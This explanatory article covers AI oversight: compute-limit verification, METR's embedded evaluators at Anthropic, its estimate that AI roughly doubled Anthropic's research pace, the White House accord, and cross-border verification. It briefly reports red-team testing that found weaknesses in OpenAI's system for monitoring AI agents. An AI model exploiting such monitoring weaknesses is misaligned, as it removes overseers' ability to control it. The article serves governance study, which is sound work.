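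A captain could break the discharge limit unseen by discharging at night. Avoiding the equipment rules was harder, because a shipowner needed help from a shipbuilder, the organisation that certified the ship and an insurer. Port inspectors could also see whether the required tanks were there and keep a ship from leaving if they were missing.

A ceiling on training runs is like the discharge limit, because an outsider has to know what the computers did to check compliance. A rule that large groups of chips may operate only at registered sites with monitoring equipment is more like the tanker rules. A chip maker could refuse to supply an unregistered site, and a single photograph of such a site could prove a breach. Security features in chips, one of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' framework, could work similarly if buyers couldn't remove them.

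The comparison has limits, though. A tanker is hard to hide and earns nothing unless it enters ports, where foreign inspectors can board it. A data centre can stay in one country for its whole life, and smugglers can move chips in boxes. The right equipment also doesn't guarantee the right conduct, since a tanker with a washing system could still pump out oil if its crew misused the system.

### Evaluators inside the company

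On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let embedded evaluators into the company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea.

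The evaluators' freedom to publish soon became a point of dispute. Anthropic's Amodei had said they should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had called for "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

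Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had received desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
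|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly dispute | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Customer data, legally protected documents and the design of the models remain off limits to the evaluators. Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the team apart from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These rules involve the secrecy trade-off, because they make leaks less likely but may require an evaluator to judge a model's risks without seeing how it works.

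Anthropic was also developing a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI said in mid-October that it was finalising contracts with its own assessors. Shorter visits had already proved useful. METR's *Updates* describe how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

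METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It is funded by donations, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. It therefore relies on Anthropic for access but not for income, and a company that can choose its evaluators can choose less troublesome ones next time. Smaller groups may have no rich donors, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money".

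Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banking is imperfect. Bank supervisors work for the state and can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes including embedded evaluators in a new law. Such a law could stop a company from withdrawing its invitation to evaluators after a bad report.

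### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already done a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than safety teams expect. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

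METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's own index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
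| The index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but called this very uncertain. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Their answers were informal, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

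Outsiders could not have reached the same estimate from public information. The investigation covered three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training since July. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With the public models alone, a critic could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

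Anthropic had written in its own account, published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

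METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's sentence matched its best estimate at the time but left out the company's doubt. This matters because the company had set a threshold for acceleration as an early warning of danger. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

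Readers can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and state which important evidence was missing. It warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to the German version in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR had also changed its mind several times about what might slow progress as it saw more detailed information, so an evaluator with less access might have stopped at one of the earlier answers.

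Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence would have increased the danger METR was measuring. But Anthropic could use the same argument to justify hiding embarrassing evidence, and only METR can say whether it did.

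METR's record gives some reason to trust it, because it has not approved every report it reviewed. In May 2026 METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, compared the redacted and full drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR also acknowledged then that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review. The 2026 investigation went much deeper, but Anthropic still supplied the data.

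### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September asks less of them than Anthropic's agreement with METR does. It is a single page, and its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
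- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner, and two clean reports may rest on very different tests.

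| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the evaluator** | The company | The company |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's, with listed exceptions | Left to each company |
| **Who receives the findings** | The public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| **Who can require changes** | The company | The board committee |

The accord's case for self-policing starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies understand their systems best, and a voluntary promise can take effect without waiting for Congress. According to the accord's text, the controls will give customers and the public confidence, and governments may later turn them into law. Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing" and did not want to hold back an industry that was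 driving economic growth. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", although it creates no new regulatory requirements.

Critics compare self-regulation by AI companies to asking the largest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The American nuclear industry is a fairer comparison, since its self-regulation had some success. But its operators faced consequences for a poor grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and a regulator could shut the Peach Bottom plant when INPO's warnings failed. The AI companies plan to develop common standards, so they could adopt similar grades, but creating a regulator with similar powers would require legislation.

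Some important companies are also missing from the accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

### What a foreign government can learn from a domestic check

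Washington learns more than Beijing does from a clean report by an American evaluator. Washington knows whether it has a secret project of its own, so it mainly worries that a company is hiding something. Beijing also has to worry that Washington and the company are hiding something together.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the United States is keeping to a ceiling on training runs, a 10% chance that a company is breaking it alone, and a 20% chance that the government is behind a breach. Embedded evaluators would discover 80% of the breaches by a company acting alone and none of those the government is behind.

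| | Estimated chance of a breach before a clean report | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| **The American government, which knows it is not involved** | 12.5% | 3% |
| **The Chinese government** | 30% | 24% |

The evaluators would have done the same work for both governments, but most of Beijing's doubt would remain. These invented numbers would look better if evaluators sometimes noticed a government's involvement and felt free to report it, but a government can classify a project, make disclosure a crime, and place the work in a laboratory that no evaluator has entered. Beijing would face the same disbelief if it relied on a Chinese institute to vouch for Chinese developers.

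Redactions make the problem worse. A foreign government would most like to see how much computation a developer has used and why its models are improving, but that information could also help a rival. The government would therefore receive METR's conclusion with much of the evidence removed. Allies receive intelligence briefings in this form, but the government would lack an ally's reasons to believe the conclusion.

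Governments could make domestic checks more convincing by giving the rival a role in them. The rival could help choose which runs the evaluators audit, using the exchange of fingerprints described earlier, and could keep the fingerprints of all the records. It might also nominate some evaluators from a neutral country. These steps would stop a company from choosing which of its declared runs the evaluators saw, but they wouldn't reveal any run it hadn't declared.

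Daley's imagined agreement goes further by having national laws require developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two don't match. It would have to work quickly, because a warning about a forbidden training run is too late once someone has trained and copied the model.

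Daley would start testing such equipment before governments settle their positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the ban on nuclear tests, spending two decades developing and trying out methods that became part of the 1996 treaty's verification system. He proposes much shorter rounds of testing for AI. These could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones among developers, chip makers and scientists.
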